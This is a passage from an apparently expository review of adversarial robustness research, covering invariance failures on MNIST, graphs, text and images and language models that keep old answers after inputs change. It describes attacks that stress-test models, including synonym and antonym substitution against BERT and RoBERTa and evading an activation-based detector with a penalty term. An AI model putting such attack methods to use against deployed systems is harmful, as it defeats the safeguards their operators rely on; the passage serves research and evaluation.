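Training on both kinds of example at once gave the best compromise. It scored 10 points lower than adversarial training on sensitivity attacks and 13 points higher on invariance images. No method matched the ordinary network's 80.0% on invariance images, and training an ordinary network on invariance examples alone slightly lowered its score. Five hundred examples may be too few. Results also fluctuated during training. At one point the combined method reached 87% on sensitivity attacks and 76% on invariance images, but Rauter and colleagues chose that point after seeing the scores.

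The experiment also showed how much depends on human labels. When Rauter and colleagues used the labels the program had assigned, the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. The remedy is therefore laborious, because someone has to look at every training example of this kind.

### Whether MNIST is a special case

All of these experiments use MNIST, which researchers widely regard as a poor test of defences. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, and its classes are unusually far apart. Tramèr and colleagues accept this but chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks were robust to large changes. They argue that networks are not yet robust enough on other datasets for the problem to show. Jacobsen and colleagues add that norm-ball defences are more likely to work on MNIST than on any other image task.

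This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the claim about other images was still a prediction. Later work has tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and text. In *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from 25 people to decide which parts of more complex images to cover or replace. They found that invariance examples are possible for these images but need careful construction.

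Some of the best evidence from outside MNIST comes from *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), which studied graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph using each node's features and connections. An attacker may add or remove a limited number of connections. Most nodes in real graphs have few connections, so even a small limit can let an attacker replace all of a node's neighbours. It is then hard for a person to judge whether the node's label should change.

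Gosch and colleagues solved the labelling problem by generating random graphs from known rules. Each node belongs to one of two classes. The probability that two nodes are connected depends on whether they share a class, and each node's features come from a normal distribution that depends on its class. A formula gives the most likely class of any node, before or after an attack, and serves as the oracle.

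For most nodes, the usual attack limits included many graphs in which the most likely class had changed. Every graph network tested kept the same prediction for many nodes even after the most likely class had changed, a failure called over-robustness. This accounted for a considerable part of the robustness found with the usual measure. Combining the networks with label propagation, which spreads the known labels of other nodes along the graph's connections, made them much less over-robust without reducing accuracy or robustness to real adversarial changes.

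Their results support the general argument, since neither human judgement nor the peculiarities of MNIST can explain them. They also make the claim of a "fundamental" trade-off more precise. Gosch and colleagues proved that if the oracle determines which changes should alter the answer, one classifier can be optimal in accuracy, sensitivity and invariance at once, at least when it classifies a single node newly added to the graph. The trade-off appears when a fixed limit on the number of changes replaces the oracle.

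### Whether the radius was too large

Another possible reply is that a radius of 0.4 was a mistake. If people can turn 88% of digits into other digits within that radius, no network should be required to ignore such changes. Yang and colleagues list 0.1 as the typical radius for MNIST, and none of the human tests used changes that small.

For the certified network this reply is largely correct. Its certificates would mean what they appear to mean if the radius were small enough to exclude images of other digits, and Tramèr and colleagues themselves call for choosing the radius more carefully. But 0.3 has been a standard radius for MNIST since Mądry and colleagues, and at least a fifth to a quarter of the balls of that radius seem to contain an image of another digit.

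Using a smaller radius doesn't avoid the other problem, that training even within cautious limits lowers a network's agreement with people on larger changes. The network's errors on the invariance images don't violate its robustness requirement, because those images are outside its norm ball, but it recognizes them less accurately than an undefended network does. The argument from ε*(x) does not predict this, since it implies errors only inside the ball. A plausible explanation is that the network meets the requirement by relying on features that are more robust than necessary. However, the evidence for an effect at small radii is limited to one network design and a few dozen relabelled digits.

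### The internal features of robust networks

The result that seems to conflict most with these findings comes from *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). The researchers repeated the search for feature adversaries, which adjusts one photograph until the network's activations match those for a target photograph. At first they set no limit on the size of the change.

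With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, as in the earlier work, but with an adversarially trained one it looked like the target. It also did so when the search started from random noise, and when the target came from a class the network had never seen. The search could closely match the target's activations only when it was allowed to move much farther from the starting photograph than the radius used in training. By this test, adversarial training makes a network less invariant.

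Tramèr and colleagues reply that they study the predicted label under small changes, whereas Engstrom and colleagues study activations under changes of any size. The distinction holds because many different activations lead to the same label. A robust network may therefore represent a 3 and the 5 made from it by different activations and still label both "3".

The radius probably matters as well. Engstrom and colleagues trained on photographs with a small ℓ2 radius, within which few changes affect what the picture shows. Such training mostly removes responses to patterns that people don't use, so the activations can follow the visible content more closely. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3 or 0.4, the training also penalizes responses to strokes that turn one digit into another. If this explanation is right, adversarial training should move a network closer to human judgement up to some radius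 and further from it beyond that. The MNIST results don't fit this pattern, because even the networks trained with small radii agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

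## 2020–2026: the trade-off in text and natural images, and substitutes for the norm ball

Chen and colleagues used their synonym and antonym attacks to test whether the trade-off found on MNIST also occurs in text. They asked whether training a language model to ignore synonyms also makes it ignore antonyms.

### Synonyms and antonyms

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on MNLI, a dataset with the same task and labels as SNLI. Both attacks rank the words by importance to the model and try replacements with the same part of speech. The synonyms come from GloVe, a collection of word vectors, and must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word. The antonyms come from WordNet, a lexical database. The synonym attack succeeds if the model's answer changes, and the antonym attack succeeds if it stays the same. The antonym attack leaves out pairs labeled "neutral", because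 an antonym often wouldn't change that label.

They compared ordinary training with two defences against synonym substitution. SAFER (2020) swaps words for random synonyms at every training step and keeps the original label. A2T (2021) is a form of adversarial training for text. The table also includes their own method, balanced adversarial training.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
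|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made the synonym attack about 70% less successful, but it raised the success of the antonym attack by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Training with smaller batches strengthened both effects. The antonym attack also became 2 to 9 points more successful on three other datasets.

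A2T gave less protection against synonym attacks and hardly changed the results for antonym attacks. On QQP, a dataset of duplicate questions, it lowered the success rate of both attacks on BERT, from 21.2% to 14.7% for synonyms and from 44.9% to 36.3% for antonyms. The A2T figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little. But the results suggest that the trade-off depends on how strongly and by what method a model is trained against synonym attacks.

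Chen and colleagues blame distance-oracle misalignment, the mismatch between distances and true labels that Tramèr and colleagues described for images. This is plausible because word vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts. If some antonyms got into the synonym lists, SAFER would have directly trained the models to ignore those substitutions.

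Results from a third attack, which adds or removes a negation (for example, changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it"), fit this explanation. SAFER made models more vulnerable to this attack on QQP, but Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off on MNLI. So SAFER does not seem to make a model ignore every change of meaning.

### Training on both kinds of example

Balanced adversarial training makes two altered copies of each training input x, one with synonyms (x_s) and one with an antonym (x_a). It then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

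max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two inputs, based on cosine similarity and ranging from 0 to 1, and the margin m is 1. If the synonym copy is at a distance of 0.1 from the original and the antonym copy at 0.2, the penalty is 0.9. The penalty is zero only when the synonym copy is at distance 0 and the antonym copy at distance 1. A second version, which penalizes the two distances separately, gave similar results.

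The method made both synonym and antonym attacks less successful than they were against ordinary training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On QQP, the success rate of antonym attacks fell from 44.9% to 16.2% for BERT and from 40.5% to 13.0% for RoBERTa. But the method protects much less well against synonym attacks than SAFER does, so it is a compromise between resisting the two kinds of attack.

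The reported gains against antonym attacks are hard to interpret because swapping in an antonym does not always change the true label. When it doesn't, the model is right to keep its answer, but the attack still counts as a success. The attack also searches for swaps that leave the model's answer unchanged, so it will tend to find ones that don't change the true label. When Welbl and colleagues checked successful word swaps in reading comprehension by hand, only about half were valid.

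The same problem affects the measured improvement. A model that changes its answer after every antonym swap would get a perfect score, even when the original answer was still correct. The penalty pushes the antonym copy away without specifying its new label, whereas the people who rewrote reviews for Kaushik and colleagues supplied one. Training and testing also use the same kind of antonym swap. A fairer test would use edits written by people and check whether the model's new answer is correct, as well as whether it changed.

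For images, the nearest equivalent is the joint training that Rauter and colleagues tried on MNIST, which was also a compromise. Whether it is better than adversarial training alone depends on the attacks one expects. If a share ψ of them are invariance examples, overall accuracy is

ψ × (accuracy on invariance examples) + (1 − ψ) × (accuracy on sensitivity attacks)

Joint training gives the highest value when ψ is between 0.43 and 0.90. Adversarial training does better below that range, and ordinary training does better above it. Each accuracy comes from only 100 images, so these limits are approximate.

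### How large a change alters a photograph

MNIST digits are easy to turn into other digits, but it is less obvious that a small norm ball around a photograph contains an image with a different label. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label images. Some saw unaltered images, some saw adversarial images designed to look like the originals, and the rest saw images altered by about the same amount to mislead both people and a network.

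For MNIST, one of the researchers made the misleading images by hand. For CIFAR-10, a program made them by lowering the two images' structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike they look. The table shows how often people gave the original label.

| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Made to look similar | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
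| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two changes of the same size can therefore have very different effects on people. On MNIST, people were also confident in their new answers, averaging 4.19 out of 5. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell from well above 4 on unaltered images to about 3 on the misleading ones. Many of the misleading images had probably lost their original label without gaining another, so they would not count as invariance examples.

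The changes to CIFAR-10 images were also larger than those in standard tests. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is 25.5/255, about three times the usual 8/255, and an ℓ2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller limits might make it impossible to mislead people.

#### Attacks at the usual limit

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual limit on perturbation size. Their best CIFAR-10 network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, a drop of about 25% from their accuracy on the unaltered versions.

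Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most raters gave the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a recognizable picture of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

For about 3% of all test images, the attack found a picture of a different class within 8/255, and for about another 4% it found a picture with no clear label. The true shares are probably higher, because AutoAttack is designed to fool the network rather than people. On MNIST, a person who set out to change the label succeeded far more often than a program did. However, the three raters, all from the research team, were a small and unrepresentative panel.

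These pictures also show that the usual score can reward excessive invariance, because it marks a network's answer as an error even when people agree with the network on the new class. Without the 727 invalid images, robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks used during training can also produce invalid images, so adversarial training may teach networks some of these errors.

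A 2023 study by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that adversarial images fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Faint patterns that hardly affect people can fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a robust network has to change something more visible. As networks become more robust, a larger share of successful attacks may therefore change the true label. This fits the prediction by Tramèr and colleagues that the conflict would appear on other datasets once networks became robust enough. It does not yet show that robust CIFAR-10 networks are excessively invariant, because in these cases the networks did change their answers.

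### Whether people's own answers are stable

All of these comparisons treat human judgement as the standard, but adversarial perturbations can affect people too, so it is unclear which human answer should count.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, built perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once while changing each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255. Each network had an added first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They showed the altered photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they showed other images with the perturbation flipped upside down, so that it had the same size but no longer matched the picture.

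*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with the same design, people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial images than on controls (95% confidence interval). With unlimited time, people choosing between cats and dogs still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of controls. Some of this difference may come from perturbations covering important details of the picture.

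Veerabadran and colleagues therefore tried a different method, with smaller perturbations of 2 to 16 out of 255 and no time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people chose the version that networks scored as more cat-like slightly more often than chance. The 95% intervals for the excess were 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation.

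This is good evidence that people respond to some of the same patterns as networks, so the claim that people never use non-robust features is too strong. But someone who picks one of two vases as slightly more cat-like can still call it a vase, and an effect of about 5 points on a forced choice would rarely change the label that a panel agrees on.

Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), which also covered digits, photographs and 3D objects, reported that people could often anticipate a network's label, even for images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found only weak agreement between people and networks, which fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. It attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated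 guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues made such guesses less likely by using two versions of one photograph, with the same main content in both.

Elsayed and colleagues also point out that if the true label is whatever people answer, people can never be wrong, so adversarial examples for people are impossible by definition. They instead treated the label of the unaltered photograph as correct, assuming that their perturbations were too small to change it. That assumption is reasonable when someone glances at a cat for 63 milliseconds and calls it a dog, but not for Bartoldson and colleagues' horse, which became unrecognizable. A practical oracle therefore needs people with enough time to look, and a rule for cases where they disagree.

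### Dropping the distance, or learning a better one

The most direct way to avoid a misaligned distance is to use no distance, as in Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition from 2018. In the same year, Tom Brown and colleagues proposed a contest that also had no distance limit. Attackers could submit any image whose content was clear to people, and they won if the defender's model confidently mislabelled it.

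Such unrestricted examples avoid the misalignment problem because they don't depend on the assumption that nearby inputs share a label. But people have to judge every successful attack, and the test no longer separates sensitivity from invariance.

Another option is to keep the ball but measure distance in a way that matches human vision better. A learned perceptual distance compares two images by their activations in a neural network:

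d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where φ(x) stands for the activations, usually rescaled. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi built a threat model on such a distance in 2021. Networks that they trained against it also resisted kinds of attack that the training had not included. DreamSim, a later measure, uses a network that its developers fine-tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike.

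These distances are small for many harmless changes, such as blur. But φ is a neural network and can have both of the faults that the distance is meant to help measure. An invisible change can produce a large distance if φ is too sensitive, and two pictures of different objects can be almost at distance zero if it is too invariant, as Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries were. Researchers have also successfully attacked the learned distances. So a perceptual ball may contain fewer wrongly labelled images than a norm ball, but it is not guaranteed to contain none.

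### A measure that depends on direction

In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of how unsafe a change to an image is that needs no trained network. A large change in one direction can be harmless, while a smaller change in another can turn the image into something else. Training images of other classes give some idea of which directions are unsafe.

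For an image x, a change δ and a training image x̃ from another class, they calculate

max(0, δ·(x̃ − x)) / (½‖x̃ − x‖²)

and take the largest value over all the chosen x̃. They call this the projected displacement. The usual limit is 1, which a change straight towards x̃ reaches halfway. A change at right angles to every such direction has a value of 0, however large it is. This is why random noise usually gets a low value. For ImageNet, they use 50 images from each of the other 999 classes, or 49,950 directions for each x.

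They also define an exact version, which considers every direction and replaces half the distance to x̃ with the distance at which the true label first changes. They prove that the oracle never changes its label within a limit of 1. Robustness within this limit therefore never requires a classifier to give a wrong label, which removes the invariance errors that the norm ball forces.

It does so by using the oracle's label for every possible image, which is what a classifier is supposed to learn. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' argument that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. The exact version also leaves out some harmless changes, because the set of changes it permits is always convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its members), while the images of a class may form a more irregular shape.

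The practical version can still allow the label to change. Suppose x is a 3, x̃ is a 5, and they differ in 100 pixels, each black in one and white in the other. Changing only 20 of these pixels might be enough for people to see a 5. Then δ·(x̃ − x) is 20 and ‖x̃ − x‖² is 100, and dividing 20 by half of 100 gives a value of 0.4. If no other training image gives a higher value, the change counts as safe. In a case like this, the measure only detects a change that covers at least half of the difference between the two images.

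#### What the ImageNet tests found

Muthukumar and colleagues tested whether the measure separates safe changes from unsafe ones. The safe changes were 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five levels of severity, and the unsafe changes were the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. No ℓ∞ limit excluded the unsafe changes without excluding many of the safe ones. Projected displacement and DreamSim could exclude the unsafe changes while keeping most of the safe ones.

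This is a clear improvement on the ℓ∞ norm, but the unsafe changes were easy to catch because each one replaced a whole photograph with another, which is the kind of change the measure is designed to detect. The problems on MNIST came from small edits that change the true label, and the test included no edits of this kind, such as replacing one object in a scene.

They then tested six robust ImageNet networks with attacks of up to 16/255, adjusted to also stay within the new limit. Robust accuracy rose for all six, from 25% to 32% for the best network and from 4% to 17% for the worst. Muthukumar and colleagues saw the increase as a sign that the new limit removes unsafe changes, but any extra restriction on the attacker would normally raise accuracy. They also adjusted each attack only after it had finished, and an attack designed for the new limit from the start might do better.

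The measure has the advantage that researchers can build information about the task into it. In one version, a mask restricts the measure to the object in the photograph, so changes to the background have a value of 0. This makes sense if the background should never affect the answer. For the six networks, the mask hardly changed robust accuracy, which suggests that the attacks had mostly altered the object.

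### Large changes that leave the answer alone

All of these measures limit how far an attacker can go. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the limit. The attacker has to move the image at least a distance ε away while the network keeps its correct answer:

min over x′ of L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

The program works like projected gradient descent in reverse. At each step, it changes the image to lower the loss on the original label y. If the image is still inside the ball of radius ε, the program pushes it out to the surface.

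The attack succeeded almost every time. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the original label with nearly 100% confidence, even when the image had turned into coloured noise. Five people labelled some of the same images and could choose "cannot tell". The table shows the results.

| ℓ2 distance | Network correct | People correct | People who could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% |
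| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% |

Each row below the first is based on fewer than 20 judgements, but the gap at a distance of 16 is too large to be chance. People did about as badly with random noise of the same size, so only the network's unchanged confidence needs a special explanation. A second network, which the attack had not targeted, classified 48.5% of the images at a distance of 16 correctly, so much of what kept the first network confident was specific to it.

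Adversarial training gave no protection. A network with 45% robust accuracy against ordinary attacks kept its answer on every image from the reversed attack. Borji reported a correlation of about −0.02 between the two kinds of robustness and concluded that they are unrelated. But the attack succeeded nearly every time on every network, so there was little variation for a correlation to measure. It is safer to conclude only that resistance to small perturbations does not prevent this failure.

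Detectors that look for low confidence also missed every image, because the network classified them with high confidence. A detector that compares activations with those of normal images caught all of them. But when the attacker added a small penalty for unusual activations, detection fell to 0% and the attack worked as well as before.

People said they could not tell what most of these images showed, so those images are not invariance examples. They resemble Feng and colleagues' shortened questions and Carter and colleagues' masked photographs, where the network is confident about an input with no true label.

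The reversed limit does not solve the misalignment problem either. This test relies on distant images losing their label, much as the norm ball relies on nearby ones keeping it. On MNIST, a second network still recognized 94% of the altered digits at the largest distance, so people could probably read most of them too. In two CIFAR-10 examples from Sharif and colleagues, a dog and a horse are still easy to recognize after a slight rotation and shift, although each picture is at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 from its original, about as far as the images of coloured noise.

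## 2021–2026: language models that keep the answer when the question changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. To use one as a classifier, researchers end the text with a question and a list of permitted answers, such as "entailment, neutral, or contradiction", and take the most probable of these as the predicted label. Older models such as BERT first need fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. When a model writes a free answer, such as a number or a program, an invariance failure means giving the old answer after the question has changed and a different answer is correct.

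### Shuffled and missing words

Earlier attacks on reading comprehension had shown that models could answer questions with most of the words removed. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested whether word order mattered on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. They took examples that BERT and two related models had classified correctly, half from each of two classes, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. A model that rejected every scrambled sentence would score 50%. On five of the six two-class tasks, the models scored between 76% and 89%. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, they scored 51%, so the same kinds of model could detect scrambled words when the task required it.

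Some of these unchanged answers are reasonable, since "the film's performances are thrilling" is positive in any order. Swapping two nouns is a better test because it often produces a grammatical sentence with a new meaning. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On QQP, the dataset of duplicate questions, the models scored 86.9% after such swaps. Half of the pairs were originally duplicates, so the models must have kept the label "duplicate" for at least 73.8% of that half, although many of those pairs were no longer duplicates.

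Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, scrambled both sentences of each MNLI pair in 100 ways, so that no word kept its place. When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also gave the correct label to 70.7% of the scrambled versions, about twice the rate for guessing. It labelled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the pairs, but that figure means little, because someone guessing among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

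Two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because Sinha and colleagues had picked pairs it got right, so the comparison overstates the model's advantage. They also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. This did not reduce its accuracy on normal pairs, but the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled scrambling fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score by giving every scrambled pair the same label.

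In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed whole classes of words instead. Without nouns, the hypothesis "The third plant was a different type from the first two" becomes "The third was a different from the first two". BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 69.8% when they removed every noun from the test pairs, and to 52.9% when they kept only nouns and verbs. BERT fine-tuned on noun-free pairs scored 73.4% on other noun-free pairs, so the remaining words must carry a lot of information about the label.

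Like the shortened questions in earlier studies, most of these altered sentences have no clear true label, so the results don't show whether a model would ignore a noun that changed the correct answer.

### What language models keep without nouns

In November 2026, Aarne Talman returned to the question with larger models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models alongside fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa. A language model might label a noun-free pair correctly because the original was in its training data and it recognizes what is left, or because the remaining words are enough to predict the label, as they were for BERT.

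They compared MNLI with ANLI, a harder dataset whose writers had to invent hypotheses that fooled a strong model. To compare models with different normal scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s is the score on altered or clean pairs, and c is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% with three labels. For example, OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on clean MNLI pairs and 73.3% on pairs without nouns, so it kept 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, or 70%.

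Removing words can also push a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of clean MNLI pairs but 87% of noun-free ones. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis averaged the model's score for each answer over all the altered pairs and subtracted that average before choosing the highest-scoring answer. If the missing nouns raise the score of "neutral" equally for every pair, the subtraction cancels the increase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance before the correction and 49% after it.

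The table shows R after all nouns are removed. The last two columns are for new pairs made for the study. There were no answer scores for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, so their figures are not corrected for bias. RoBERTa's figures are not corrected either.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% | 75% | 57% |
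| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% | 54% | 45% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% | 52% | 37% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% | 50% | 42% |

Every model that answers directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, which writes out its reasoning before answering, kept almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. But it is a single model, tested on only 400 pairs from each dataset, and its accuracy on clean MNLI pairs was unusually low at 71.8%, so it is too early to credit reasoning for the difference.

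#### Memorization or surface cues

Memorization does not seem to explain the results, because it should make models do better on altered pairs whose text was in their training data. The OLMo models' training data are public, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related earlier version for sequences of 13 words or word parts. They found the premises of over 70% of pairs in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% for MNLI. The models had therefore probably seen more of the ANLI text, yet they kept less of their performance on ANLI when the pairs were altered.

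They also compared pairs with and without a known premise in 80 combinations of model, dataset and alteration. Seven differences were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and they went in both directions. The search could not detect paraphrased copies, and other models may have had different training data.

The evidence for surface cues is stronger. People who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", so some labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labels 54.3% of MNLI pairs correctly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called these pairs easy and the others hard. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not", it lost more on easy pairs. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B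 showed the same pattern, but the other models did not show it consistently.

To rule out memorization, the researchers made 368 new pairs, mostly with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses for 316 pairs, imitating MNLI in 168 and avoiding its best-known cues in 148. The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any pair that drew a disagreement or a complaint.

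With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their answers on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cue words. With only nouns and verbs left, the order reversed in all seven models tested. They kept 42–59% of their answers on the MNLI-style pairs and 62–74% on the pairs without cue words. Memorization can't explain this, because none of the models had seen the pairs. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as hypothesis length, and most pairs had only one human label. But length alone would not easily explain why the order reverses when the cue words are removed.

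This looks like the neglect of further evidence that Jacobsen and colleagues attributed to cross-entropy, but the finding is weaker. The eight models scored between 93% and 98% on complete pairs without cues, so they could use the nouns when they had them. A good score on noun-free pairs is mainly evidence of how people wrote MNLI.

Background knowledge, like cues, can let a model keep its answer when the evidence is removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions that come with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance, measured by how well their scores separated "yes" from "no". A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the answers could not be guessed from the wording. The models probably relied on background knowledge of biology,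 so they were right to keep their answers, as a doctor would be.

### Programming tasks with a changed requirement

A clearer test changes the question so that the old answer is wrong. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, did this with 50 exercises from the programming site LeetCode. They tested GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. They altered each exercise up to ten times in a row, in one of three ways:

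- delete a tenth of the words at each step
- reverse a key word, for example by changing "max" to "min"
- replace a common word with a technical one, for example "characters" with "phonemes".

They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original exercise. A program that still passes after "max" has become "min" has probably solved the old problem. When words were replaced with their opposites, 46% of programs still passed. Ismailov and Asanova counted the other 54% as having adapted, but a program can fail the old tests without meeting the new requirement, and between 8% and 15% failed them before any change. The 46% seems to be an average over one to ten replacements. Since fewer programs passed as more words were replaced, the share that passed after a single replacement was probably higher than 46%.

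Alternatively, the models may have noticed the change and taken it for a typo. If the instructions ask for the minimum but the function is called "findMax", a programmer might reasonably follow the name. Ismailov and Asanova partly tested this by repeating the experiment with a neutral function name. The pass rate fell to 34%, so the name accounts for some of the old solutions. The rest are harder to explain as typo corrections, although other parts of the exercise may still have pointed to the original task.

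The other two alterations are weaker evidence of a fault, because a good programmer can also often guess a familiar task correctly from its name and a few surviving words. With the function name intact, programs passed 85% of the time on average after deletions. With a neutral name, the median fell to 65%. The paper describes the deletions as removing 90% of the text, but removing a tenth of what remains ten times would leave 35%.

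The case for changing the answer was even weaker with the technical words. One exercise defines a segment as an unbroken run of "non-space characters" and asks how many segments a string contains. When "phonemes" or "morphemes" replaced "characters", every model still split the string at the spaces. Ismailov and Asanova treat this as a failure to adapt, but spaces still separate the segments, so the old program is arguably the best answer to an oddly worded question.

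According to the abstract, the reasoning models were less sensitive to reversed words, but in the results their pass rate on these words was 1.6 points higher, which was not statistically significant. Their pass rate on technical words was 4.0 points higher, which was statistically significant.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and riddles. Each variant keeps the original's general form but changes details so that the answer is different. The paper tested six closed models, released between October 2024 and May 2025, and five open ones. The models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles. The table shows the closed models' accuracy on the variants, as judged by three people.

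| Model | Correct variants |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |

o3, which reasons before it answers, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while the reverse happened only three times. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but the gap is large. Reasoning also cannot be the whole explanation, because the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.7%, well above GPT-4o. Telling the open models not to make assumptions or use outside knowledge raised their scores by between 4.7 and 10.1 points.

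Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute many of the errors to "phantom recall", in which a model repeats the remembered solution to the original puzzle. This would be an invariance failure. But a model can also get a variant wrong without giving the old answer, and the categories they used to analyse reasoning steps, such as "unsupported assumption", don't distinguish repeated old answers from other errors.

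Some of the variants also have debatable answers. In one, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without using the bridge and without getting "a single fur wet", while the man is soaked. In the familiar version of the riddle, the river is frozen, but here the intended answer seems to be that the dog has no fur. The researchers rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, and for this one they asked whether a frozen river or a bald dog was more likely. A panel of people might not agree on the answer to the open version, in which case it would have no true label.

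### Mathematics problems that need a new method

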